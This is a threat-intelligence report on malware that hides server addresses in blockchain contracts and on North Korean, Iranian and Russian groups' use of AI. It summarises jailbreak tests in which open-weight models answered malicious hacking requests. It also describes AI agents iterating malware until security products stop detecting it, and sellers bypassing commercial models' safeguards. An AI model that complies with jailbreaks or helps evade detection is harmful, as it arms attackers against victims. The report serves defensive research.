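The Beer cluster fits Chainalysis's description of the Russian-language service, and Unit 42's findings connect it to LenAI. Unit 42 found that an address associated with LenAI had written new server names to a contract, including one ending in .beer. Sekoia named the cluster after this unusual ending. If that server belonged to a rental customer, LenAI signed and paid for the customer's updates, so investigators would need other evidence, such as LenAI's customer records or messages, to identify the customer.

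A buyer of the source code can set up contracts from a new wallet that has no link to LenAI, though the code still looks like LenAI's. Unit 42 found nearly identical contracts in its three Aeternum samples and concluded that a single group was refining the code. The gradual improvements do suggest a single developer, but LenAI was offering that code for $4,000, so each sample could have had a different operator.

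The number of contracts doesn't show how many customers there are. LevelBlue found one Polygon address that had created more than 15 contracts since 11 March 2026. Unit 42 associates a different address with LenAI, so this one may be another of LenAI's wallets or may belong to a customer with a large operation. In May 2026, a developer whose software appears on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, counted 184 contracts created by LenAI's main wallet, while the research team KrakenLabs had published only 32. Some of the 184 were probably tests, and one customer could use several.

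Other criminals can also copy the method. Beardslee describes a backdoor on a small European business's website that closely resembled ErrTraffic's, but its script read a contract on BNB Smart Chain's test network. Developers use such networks to try out contracts with coins that have no value, so attackers can post updates there for free. LevelBlue found that ClearFake uses the same test network. A count of malicious writes on only the main networks would leave out this activity.

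Such similarities make some analysts cautious about naming the product. OPSWAT said the evidence from attacks it studied "points strongly" to ErrTraffic, but it would not confirm the match.

Even a confirmed match would not show whether the customer was a criminal or a government. The Iranian group MuddyWater appears to have used malware from Russian-speaking suppliers, so an analyst who looked only at the supplier could have called those attacks Russia-linked.

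### What the use of Russian shows

LenAI appears to work in Russian. Censys' *ErrTraffic* reports that LenAI advertised the product on Russian-language forums, and Trinity Cyber found that customers get a control panel in Russian. Infostealers' *The Industrialization of “ClickFix”* lists countries where ErrTraffic will not deliver malware, including Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Tsundere botnet also avoids former Soviet countries.

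One Aeternum sample that Unit 42 examined sent its operators a report on the infected computer with a heading in Russian. The sample had downloaded a harmless copy of PuTTY, which Unit 42 took to be a test, and a file that collects system information. Qrator Labs reproduced screenshots from the seller, LenAI, that show contracts named "putty.exe" and "Get Sys Info DLL", so the sample may have been LenAI's own test version. In that case, the Russian heading is evidence about the seller rather than the customers.

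None of this shows where LenAI lives. Russian-speaking criminals work in several countries, and Trend Micro has written about the changing relations between criminals in different countries. Someone in Russia, Belarus or Kazakhstan would have a similar reason to block victims in all three.

The evidence also shows no sign of state direction. The products are sold to strangers, who mostly use them to steal passwords and make money in other ways. The seller avoids victims at home, which suggests fear of the local police, although some criminals with official protection may follow the same rule.

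Recorded Future (2025) cites leaked chats and investigative reporting on Russian cybercriminal groups whose senior members had relationships with Russian intelligence services. Some supplied data or carried out tasks, and others used bribes or political connections to avoid punishment. The suppliers on Polygon could have a similar relationship with the state, but these cases aren't evidence that they do.

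### REVSTEALER and its backup address

REVSTEALER is a Windows program that steals passwords and other personal data and keeps backup server addresses in Polygon contracts. Elastic, a software and security company, published an analysis of it in 2026. The summary of Elastic Security Labs' *REVSTEALER ramps up* gives the activity a tracking number, REF2859, but names no country, language or seller. On that evidence, REVSTEALER doesn't belong with the Russia-linked groups, even though it uses the same blockchain.

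REVSTEALER takes data from browsers, VPN applications, password managers, cryptocurrency wallets and gaming platforms, according to the summary reproduced in OffSeq's *REVSTEALER ramps up*. SC Media also lists Windows' own password store, messaging applications and documents. The malware sends data to its server as it finds it, so it never leaves a large archive on the disk that security software might notice.

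Many of the intended victims are gamers. The attackers advertise fake game cheats through hijacked YouTube channels, and other copies of the malware pose as Slack or the file-sharing program qBittorrent. *RevStealer* (Uzan, 2026) describes a version hidden in a fake desktop application called "Claude Opus 5 Free Desktop", which the attackers distributed through GitHub. The range of lures might mean that several customers rent the malware, but a single group could also be using them all.

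REVSTEALER contacts its main server first. If it can't reach that server, it reads a backup address from a Polygon contract, according to Morphisec, the security company that published Uzan's report. An infection may involve no blockchain query as long as the main server works.

The backup also doesn't need frequent updates, so REVSTEALER could infect many computers while adding very little to Chainalysis's count. Elastic identified about 4,700 samples over a year, which are distinct files rather than victims but suggest an active operation.

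Morphisec describes the theft as a single short burst, after which the malware does not stay on the computer. CraftedSignal (2026) reports additional modules, including a cryptocurrency miner, that do stay and also use Polygon contracts. Both descriptions can be right if the stealer finishes its work and leaves the modules behind. A durable source of server addresses is more useful to the modules than to the stealer, which needs a working server only briefly. A miner may run for months, and its operators might have to replace the server several times.

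### DeadLock and GachiLoader

DeadLock is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to restore them. It leaves a web page on the victim's computer with a chat window for contacting the attackers. Group-IB, a security company, found that the page sends messages through a proxy server and gets that server's address from a smart contract on the Polygon blockchain. If the attackers move the server, victims can continue negotiating from the same page.

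Group-IB does not link DeadLock to Russia or describe a rental business. It knew of few victims and no affiliate program, through which ransomware developers usually share their tools with other criminals. One address created all the contracts that Group-IB found in use. That address received money from a wallet linked to an exchange on the day it created the first contract.

The operators changed the proxy address nine times between 11 August and 13 November 2025, eight of them in the first five days. One early entry had an invalid domain ending and another pointed to a domain that didn't exist. Both were probably tests or mistakes.

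Group-IB originally found no website where the DeadLock group published stolen files, but WatchGuard examined a June 2026 version of the ransomware with a leak site built into the ransom note. The attackers can now threaten to publish the files as well as withhold the decryption key.

GachiLoader, a program that installs other malware, also finds its server through a Polygon contract. *GachiLoader pt. 3*, by ventdrop, analyzes a sample that sends stolen data to that server over an ordinary encrypted web connection. The server's domain no longer worked at the time of the analysis, but the operators could have revived the sample by writing a new address to the contract.

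## What is recorded of the groups' use of AI

Investigators have documented AI use by North Korean, Iranian and Russian state groups, and blockchain dead drops in North Korean and Iranian operations. There is much less evidence of both in a single operation. The closest cases are a North Korean organization in which one team used AI and another probably used blockchains, and the Iranian group MuddyWater, which seems to have used both within a few months but in different malware.

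The evidence of AI use also varies in quality. AI companies can examine the activity of accounts they ban, and investigators occasionally find prompts that attackers left behind. More often, the evidence is an analyst's judgment that a piece of code looks AI-written.

| Group | AI use | Blockchain dead drop |
|---|---|---|
| HexagonalRodent (North Korea) | Documented | Probably not, but a related team may use one |
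| UNC1069 (North Korea) | Documented, but only the victim reported a deepfake call | Not shown |
| MuddyWater (Iran) | Google reported it, and analysts inferred it in one backdoor | Documented, in rented malware |
| APT42 (Iran) | Documented | Not shown |
| GTG-20006 (Russia) | Documented | Not shown |
| LenAI (Russian-language seller) | Not shown | Documented |

### Inside a North Korean operation

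The most detailed account comes from the security company Expel, which began mapping the servers behind BeaverTail after it infected a customer's network in October 2025. In *Inside Lazarus*, Hutchins (2026) attributes the activity with high confidence to a state-sponsored North Korean group he calls HexagonalRodent. The group uses fake job interviews to steal cryptocurrency from developers. He has medium-high confidence that it is part of Famous Chollima, also called Void Dokkaebi.

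On the servers, Expel found web pages that the operators used to control infected computers and search stolen data. Some of the code for such pages runs in the visitor's browser, so anyone who loads a page receives that code, even without a password. Expel worked out how each page communicated with its server and built a substitute server filled with invented data. The investigators could then see the interface the operators used without logging in to their system.

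One of these pages listed cryptocurrency wallets and their balances, sorted by team and team member, but could not be used to move the money. Each team had one account, and an administrator could see all the teams. Hutchins concluded that managers used the page to track their workers' performance. A configuration mistake exposed the page's database, and Expel obtained the raw records.

The records contained six team numbers and 31 campaign identifiers. If each identifier belongs to one person, the group has 31 operators, but Expel could not confirm this. The group had taken data on 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected systems. The wallets added to the database between January and March 2026 held up to $12 million.

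That figure is the value of the coins in the wallets, not the amount the group stole. The database held wallet addresses, which let anyone look up a balance, but not the private keys needed to spend the coins. Many owners also protected their wallets with hardware devices, so the operators probably could not have emptied those wallets even with full control of the computer. Expel tried to calculate the losses and gave up, because the wallets held thousands of different tokens and the thieves mostly moved them to new addresses. It confirmed that money from at least 13 wallets reached an Ethereum address that investigators had already tied to North Korea. That address has received more than $1.1 million since 2023, some of it possibly from other campaigns.

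Expel's database covers about a tenth as many devices as the September 2026 police figures for the wider WaterPlum group, but nearly four times as many wallets. This also suggests that the database lists many wallets the group never emptied.

### What the operators did with AI

Expel's data showed the group using ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The best evidence is for two unfinished tools the group was testing, one of them a web page for reading victims' keystrokes. The operators accidentally leaked some of the prompts they used to make these tools, so Expel did not have to guess from the style of the code whether AI was used.

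Less is known about the group's main malware. BeaverTail and a similar program, OtterCookie, are not new, and their developers disguise the code, which removes most signs of how they wrote it. An earlier version of the loader for both programs contained emojis and long, formal comments explaining every step. Hutchins regards these as well-known signs of AI-generated code but "not a smoking gun".

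HexagonalRodent also used AI to make its fake employers more convincing. It invented leadership teams and gave each executive a LinkedIn profile, many with AI-generated portraits and some with photos stolen from real people. It built company websites with AI design tools. Expel could not tie every such site to the group. One site, AI Health Chains, distributed BeaverTail and OtterCookie, but another North Korean team may have run it.

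Several operators asked American AI models to check their own interview projects for malware. Job candidates had been doing the same, and advanced models often found the malicious code easily. Some candidates then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Hutchins thinks the operators wanted to make their code harder for AI to spot.

In response to Expel's findings, OpenAI said that a small number of accounts had asked about subjects such as password recovery, server security and recovering cryptocurrency wallets, all of which have legitimate uses. It described this as limited use, not sustained malware development, and said its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests. Cursor responded by blocking the user and the internet addresses involved and contacting other AI companies.

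Expel, by contrast, writes in its summary that the group makes "heavy use" of generative AI. Both descriptions can be right, because the operators spread their work over several services and OpenAI could see only what they did on its own.

Hutchins previously argued that AI would do little to lower the skill needed to write malware, because models tend to reproduce well-documented techniques, which security software already recognizes. He now partly withdraws that argument, because this group mostly attacks individuals, whose computers often have no security software.

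The malware also got past leading security products on some company computers. Hutchins suspects that this had more to do with the programming languages, JavaScript and Python, which look normal on a developer's machine, than with AI. The Help Net Security headline *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* therefore overstates AI's role. The products raised alerts after their makers added the group's server addresses.

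Expel's *The AI threat that’s actually worth worrying about from Q1 2026* draws a more modest conclusion, that AI let the group run its deception on a larger scale and lets less skilled attackers do what others were already doing.

### Whether the same team used a blockchain

HexagonalRodent probably did not use dead drops. Hutchins believes that some of the organization's earlier teams left to run their own operations, and that one of those teams is behind a more sophisticated version of BeaverTail that uses EtherHiding.

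The team numbers are consistent with such a split. Expel's records cover teams 6 to 10 and a team 101. Expel also confirmed that teams 2 and 3 exist but found that they use entirely separate servers, and it found only a mention of team 4 in the code. None of this shows which team uses blockchains, and Hutchins calls the idea a theory.

HexagonalRodent hides malware in the task files of the code editor VS Code. In a search of code repositories, Trend Micro found task files of this kind in some of the same repositories as the blockchain loader. One team may have used both, or two teams may have infected the same developer or shared an interview project.

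TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from Trend Micro's researchers, says such overlaps may occur because North Korean cells each have to finance themselves and so work independently with the same set of malware. The same programs would then appear in operations that had little else in common.

Famous Chollima therefore uses both AI and dead drops, but Expel's evidence places them in different teams. Expel's title uses the broader name "Lazarus", which does not distinguish between those teams.

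Hutchins also cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, described banning several North Korean accounts. Their owners probably wanted to improve BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret, the backdoor that UNC5342 delivered through Ethereum. Anthropic banned the accounts before their owners sent any prompts, so the case does not directly link AI to malware from a dead-drop campaign.

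### False identities and a suspected deepfake

Famous Chollima also includes North Korea's fraudulent IT workers, whose use of AI is easy to confuse with that of the malware teams. The security company CrowdStrike found that these workers had used generative AI to forge thousands of identities, alter photographs and build tools for researching jobs (Fortune, 2025). TrendAI reports that they also use face-swapping software in interviews and ChatGPT to improve their résumés and answer questions on the spot. Hutchins found no sign that HexagonalRodent does this kind of work, but according to the governments' advisory, some WaterPlum hackers do.

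Another North Korean group, UNC1069, may have used AI to impersonate a chief executive on a video call. In *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, Inman and Hernandez (2026) of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, describe how the group attacked a financial technology company in the cryptocurrency business.

The attackers hijacked a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account, used it to befriend the victim, and sent an invitation to what looked like a Zoom meeting. There the victim saw a video of the head of another cryptocurrency company. The page then faked an audio problem and gave the victim commands to fix it. Running them installed the first malware. The attackers eventually put seven families of malware on the victim's Mac.

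The victim thought the video was a deepfake, but Mandiant recovered no forensic evidence to confirm this. Real footage of the executive might have looked much the same in a short call with no working sound. Mandiant cites an earlier public report of a similar trick, which makes the victim's account more plausible.

There is better evidence that UNC1069 uses AI in other ways. Google has reported that the group used Google's Gemini models to develop tools and research targets, and Mandiant knows that the group edits images or videos with AI. None of the malware Mandiant describes needed a blockchain to find its server. One program received the server's address when it started, and another read it from an encrypted file on the victim's computer.

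Google has recorded different uses by two more North Korean groups. UNC2970 used Gemini to research defense and cybersecurity companies, including their technical jobs and salaries, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group poses as a recruiter, so this information would help it write believable offers. The tracker's May edition (2026) describes APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test code that exploits them. Google thinks this would be impractical without AI.

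### MuddyWater's AI-assisted code and rented malware

In January 2026, MuddyWater began a campaign that Group-IB calls Operation Olalampo, mainly against organizations in the Middle East and North Africa. CHAR, one of the campaign's backdoors, had emojis in four of its status messages. Group-IB took the emojis as a sign that AI had written parts of the program, because human programmers seldom include them.

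Unit 42 reached the same conclusion about a backdoor it calls LampoRAT. LampoRAT and CHAR are almost certainly the same program, because the descriptions match so closely, so the two companies are relying on the same evidence. That evidence is not very strong, since a programmer can type emojis or copy code that contains them. Group-IB also cites a Google report that MuddyWater had used Gemini to write malware. This makes AI assistance more likely, though it doesn't show that Gemini wrote any of CHAR.

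MuddyWater controlled CHAR through Telegram, not a blockchain. Other malware in the campaign used ordinary servers, one of which displayed a single-page website for an invented marketing company, with buttons that led nowhere. Group-IB thinks AI generated the website.

The group's use of the blockchain malware Tsundere and ChainShell became known in March 2026. JUMPSEC analyzed ChainShell and did not report any sign of AI in it.

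Some evidence suggests that the two sets of malware belong to overlapping operations. JUMPSEC says technical data from Unit 42 led it to one of MuddyWater's domains, which Group-IB had identified as a control server in Olalampo. *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly* (k3yp0d, 2026), which uses data from the security company SentinelOne, reports that some Tsundere infections led to hands-on activity with known MuddyWater tools. In other cases, malicious Office documents installed backdoors that appear to match those from Olalampo.

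MuddyWater may therefore have used AI-assisted code and a dead drop in the same months, perhaps with some of the same staff. But k3yp0d describes the two kinds of infection as separate cases. Finding CHAR and ChainShell on the same victim's computer would be much stronger evidence that they belonged to one operation.

Even that would not show that AI had helped MuddyWater use a blockchain, since the group appears to have rented that capability ready-made.

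APT42, another Iranian state group, used Gemini to deceive people and to write code. It used the model to find official email addresses and research targets' possible business partners. It also gave the model a target's biography and had it invent a person or situation the target might respond to. Other uses included translating text, debugging its programs and researching ways to exploit software. Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. Infy, the closest match for the suspected Iranian operation on Bitcoin, does not appear in any of these cases.

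TrendAI's report also links blockchain use and AI-written code to different Chinese groups. SHADOW-EARTH-067 uses a backdoor that can read its network settings from notes on the Stellar blockchain if its other channels fail. TrendAI attributes the AI-written code it found to Earth Krahang and Earth Naga.

### Russian state hackers and Russian-language criminals

The most extensive AI use on record for a Russian state group is by GTG-20006, and it has no known connection to blockchains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the case. The group's activity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

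The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets and preparing phishing emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it direct guests to malware. Microsoft had described that method in July 2026.

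AI agents also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents changed the malware and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, whose new detection rules used to slow attackers down.

Rewriting a program helps it avoid detection, but a dead drop is not designed for that purpose. An attacker could benefit from both, but Anthropic describes GTG-20006 delivering its malware from disposable servers and mentions no blockchain.

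Google's May report describes two more programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used in attacks on Ukrainian organizations by groups that Google links to Russia. Both contain large amounts of useless code that makes the harmful part harder to find. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Google infers that AI wrote this filler. The evidence of AI use is stronger for CANFAIL than for MuddyWater's backdoor, because comments in CANFAIL's code explain that particular blocks serve no purpose.

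None of this is evidence about the Russian-language criminals who rent out blockchain infrastructure. The analyses of LenAI's products do not show that AI helped to build them, and the "AI" in the seller's name is not evidence that it did.

Anthropic's report includes criminals, such as suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. They used Claude to break into companies and steal customer data. The affiliate Anthropic describes in most detail speaks French, so the case provides little evidence about the Russian-language market.

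### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases do not show how common each use of AI is, partly because companies publish the most striking ones. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". An earlier study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

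Anthropic had found the accounts through automated checks and its own investigations. The researchers summarized what each account did and matched the activity to techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 for how worrying the misuse is. The score adds together three parts: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score highly even if Anthropic knows of no victim, and a high score does not mean that an attack worked.

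Writing malware was the most common use, found in 560 accounts (67%). About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more accounts using Claude during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The models also improved during the year, so the same request could have produced more useful help, and a higher score, in the second half.

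The sample is not representative of attackers in general, or even of those Anthropic banned. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favors people who used Claude often or described their plans openly. They treated each account as one actor, although a group can open several. They removed identifying information, so the results can't show how many accounts belonged to North Korean, Iranian or Russian groups.

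Anthropic could use the same data to look for a link with blockchains. MITRE ATT&CK has an entry for dead drop resolvers, which JUMPSEC applied to ChainShell. Counting the accounts under that entry would be a useful start, though the count would include people who hide server addresses on ordinary websites. The study's main findings do not single out that entry.

Other companies' assessments suggest that AI has mostly sped up familiar work. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were using malware that calls on AI while it runs. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state groups gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods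 rather than replacing them. By May 2026, however, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale", and the Russian operation that Anthropic uncovered was more automated than most earlier cases.

### What AI companies cannot see

An AI company can monitor the models it runs on its own servers. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer receives no record of the prompts or answers. A group could therefore be missing from the records of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because it does not use AI, uses another company's service, or runs its own model.

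In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had planned a large attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe that they had used Gemini, but it did not name another model, and the style of the code did not identify one.

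Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could monitor for abuse much as OpenAI does. Criminals' claims to have private models are also sometimes false. Google found that Xanthorox, a service that criminals advertised as an independent AI model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed.

An AI company may not know who is using even its own service. Google describes middlemen who sell anonymous access to commercial models. In one criminal case described by Anthropic, an attacker stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The service would have recorded that activity under the victim's account.

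North Korean groups could use private models despite the country's shortage of advanced chips. TrendAI reports that they already rent hundreds of servers worldwide, partly to experiment with AI. It expects North Korea to pursue its wider AI ambitions using foreign servers and both Western and Chinese models. TrendAI doesn't report which models the groups have run on the rented servers.

AI companies also have trouble seeing what happens after a conversation ends. A user who asks for help with a program may never finish it, or may use it against thousands of people. Investigators who study victims' computers can see the finished malware but rarely how its developers made it.

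Attackers' mistakes sometimes reveal their use of AI. Besides the prompts that Expel found, TrendAI recovered several versions of an Earth Naga script in which the developers had left the AI's replies as comments. A similar mistake in the code that reads from or writes to a blockchain would be the most direct evidence that AI had helped build a dead drop.

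## Whether open-weight AI models caused the rise

Chainalysis connects the rise in malicious writes to Chinese AI models that appeared in mid-2025. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, run them privately and modify them. The company thinks capable AI tools have lowered the expertise needed to build command-and-control infrastructure.

### The argument from timing

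Operators averaged about two malicious writes a day before the open-weight models came out and about 11 a day afterwards. OpenAI or Google can block a user who abuses its service, but nobody can block a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. In a Bloomberg story published in Claims Journal, Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the cybersecurity consultancy TitanHex, said this gives malicious developers "greater control over the model and more privacy". Attackers can also remove the models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, says that releasing a model's weights is irreversible because copies spread to places where nobody can monitor them.

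The argument also applies to experienced attackers. A state group that already uses dead drops could use a private model to adapt its malware to another blockchain or disguise each new version, without risking a ban. The group would then run more campaigns and write to blockchains more often, even though the technique was old. Chainalysis similarly told Bloomberg that the models let hackers work on a larger scale, while state involvement makes the attacks more sophisticated.

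Kamluk's comment describes what the models make possible, not what these operators did. Jardine described a "clear point-in-time association" but said Chainalysis could not prove that the operators had used the models. 채 reports that Chainalysis's measurements do not point to any particular model either. International Business Times' *Hackers Are Hiding More Malware Instructions On Blockchains* (2026) nevertheless states in its headline that AI helped drive the surge.

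### Which models came out in mid-2025

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 fit the date best. All three are Chinese open-weight models that came out in July 2025 and were good at writing code. But another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had already released a capable open-weight model, R1, in January 2025 and an improved version, R1-0528, in May.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several open-weight models on the same benchmarks. CVE-Bench measures how often a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, Cybench uses hacking puzzles, and SWE-Bench Verified uses real programming problems. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

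| Model | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |

The DeepSeek models improved most on all three tests between January and May. The table omits the July models, but they are unlikely to have been a large improvement, because CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Kimi K2, only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Mid-2025 was therefore part of a steady improvement. The scores also give little reason to single out Chinese models, since the American gpt-oss did better than DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking tests. Gpt-oss was also more popular than Kimi K2 Thinking, which had less than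 5% as many first-month downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Criminals were already using AI to write malware by then. SlowMist's *2025 Mid-year Blockchain Security and AML Report* describes attackers retraining open-source models to produce malicious code. The security company Arctic Wolf searched malware collections from February 2025 to February 2026 and found signs of AI involvement in 22,331 files. It reports a sudden jump in AI-assisted malware within weeks of R1's release. If AI caused the rise in dead drops, the effect might have begun then, but Chainalysis counts those months in its earlier period, when writes still averaged two a day.

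Arctic Wolf's date is also uncertain, because its data begin a month after R1 came out and include almost nothing from before the supposed jump. The company also searched for traces that DeepSeek is especially likely to leave, such as citation markers from its web-search mode. Those markers suggest that some of the authors used DeepSeek's online service rather than a private copy, in which case DeepSeek could have seen their prompts.

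### Do the models have "no restrictions"?

Chainalysis says the models "place no restrictions on generating malicious code". *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly refers to DeepSeek's "lack of safety guardrails". Several organizations have tested such claims by sending models harmful requests and counting the refusals. Many of these tests use a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safeguards.

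The technology company Cisco ran an early test of DeepSeek R1, according to SecurityWeek. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. The research organization FAR.AI tested a newer DeepSeek model in *Security Stress Test*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the latest of these models.

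| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cisco used 50 harmful prompts with automated jailbreaking | All 50 succeeded, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% for the other models |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI made openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | It answered 94%, compared with 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI made high-risk requests, including some about cyberattacks | It refused every direct request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time |
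| GLM-5.2 | CAISI made 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | It refused most, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI set 10 tasks that involved building an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw | It refused none |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI had it build exploits and attack a simulated company network | Its safeguards did not stop it from trying |

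At least two of these models refused direct requests as their developers released them, so it is wrong to say they had "no restrictions". But their restrictions were weak. The jailbreak that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was public and had been written for an earlier DeepSeek model. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better, but it refused only when the malicious purpose was obvious.

All the tests understate what an attacker could get from a private copy. CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 results a lower bound because it used only prompts, while someone with the weights can alter the model so that it stops refusing. Chainalysis's phrase is close to the truth for a copy modified in this way. American companies also run separate filters around their models. CAISI left these on when it tested the safeguards of Claude and GPT-5.5, but it ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a private user would.

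CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models is also political. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But Cisco and FAR.AI also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to defeat. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports CAISI test results of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, and notes that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself.

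None of these tests covers the three models from July 2025. The newest models came too late to contribute much to the rise. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and Kimi K3 followed in July, while Chainalysis's data probably end around 30 June.

Model refusals may do little to stop attackers from building dead drops. A program that reads text from a smart contract isn't malicious in itself, and honest developers routinely write such programs, so an attacker might get help with that part from almost any model. Weak safeguards help attackers more with the rest of the malware, such as the code that steals passwords.

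### Private models in criminal use

Criminals have found it hard to run their own models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum members who turned to these models to avoid bans and keep their work private, but were disappointed with the results. They estimated that a useful private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. A seller of hacking tools called private models "more of a burden than something productive" and still preferred commercial ones.

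This is evidence against Chainalysis's explanation, since these people had good reason to use an unrestricted model. However, the forum posts that Check Point Research reproduces mention small models from 2023, which were far weaker than Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5. The newer models need expensive servers, but a user can rent those or go through a hosting company, with some loss of privacy. North Korean groups already rent hundreds of servers, partly to experiment with AI. Check Point Research also warns that the most capable people it studies seldom discuss their methods on forums, a limitation that applies especially to state groups.

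### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A comparison of averages before and after July 2025 can show that activity increased, but it can't show that the models caused the increase unless it rules out other changes around the same time. Chainalysis could start by publishing monthly figures. If the models were responsible, growth should have accelerated some time after their release, once operators had learned to use them. If the count was already climbing at the same pace in the spring, the models probably weren't the main cause.

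The company could also divide its data at other dates. A similar result for March or October would mean that July was not special.

A better test would compare blockchain-assisted malware with malware that finds its server through an ordinary website, such as a Telegram page or a text-sharing site. AI should help developers write both kinds about equally. If both grew fivefold, the likely cause would be something that affects all malware, possibly AI. If only the blockchain kind grew, the cause would more likely be specific to blockchains.

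Averages are also less informative when so few operators could account for the whole increase. Asking when and why each operator started would make more sense.

UNC5342, the best-documented group, began posting malware in February 2025, and most of its activity on Tron began in early June. The open-weight models released in July therefore cannot have prompted either step, though they could have helped the group expand later. LenAI moved ErrTraffic to blockchain contracts in February 2026. AI could have played a part in that move, but no published analysis shows that it did.

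The mix of operators does not fit the AI explanation very well either. In Chainalysis's data, North Korea and Iran account for about two-thirds of new activity, whereas beginners should account for much of the growth if AI had mainly lowered the skill required. By contrast, Arctic Wolf could tie only 1.4% of its AI-assisted malware files to known groups. Skilled groups may be better at removing the traces Arctic Wolf looked for, and Chainalysis may be better at identifying state groups than criminals. Even so, the two datasets seem to describe largely different people.

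### How much coding help a dead drop needs

The blockchain part of a dead drop is simple to build. Writing a contract with replaceable text is a beginner's exercise in smart-contract programming, and free software libraries handle most of the work of reading it. Necurs, Glupteba and ClearFake had all used something similar by 2023.

AI can clearly produce much larger programs than a resolver. In January 2026, Check Point Research exposed VoidLink, a sophisticated set of attack tools for Linux computers. One developer had used an AI coding tool to produce more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week, following a plan that assigned the work to three teams over 30 weeks. The tool was a commercial product from ByteDance, not a private model. AI would save an experienced developer perhaps a few hours on a resolver, though it could allow somebody who can't program to build one.

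Most updates require only another transaction and no new code. Coding help from AI models should therefore lead mainly to new contracts and new malware families, and it would not explain more frequent updates to old contracts.

AI could still increase the number of updates indirectly. Hutchins found that a North Korean team used AI to make fake employers more convincing. If this leads to more infections, the attackers have more servers to maintain and more reasons to post new addresses. AI would then have contributed to the rise without writing any of the blockchain code, and commercial models could have done so as easily as open-weight ones.

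### Other explanations for the rise

Adoption by state groups is the best-supported explanation for the rise. It began before the July models came out, and by Chainalysis's own figures the two states account for most of the increase. The figures don't show why these groups made so many more writes, but the simplest reason is that the method worked and they used it in more campaigns.

Rental services probably account for part of the rest, since their customers need neither coding skills nor AI. But ErrTraffic switched to blockchain contracts late, so it could have added to the count only in the last few months of the period.

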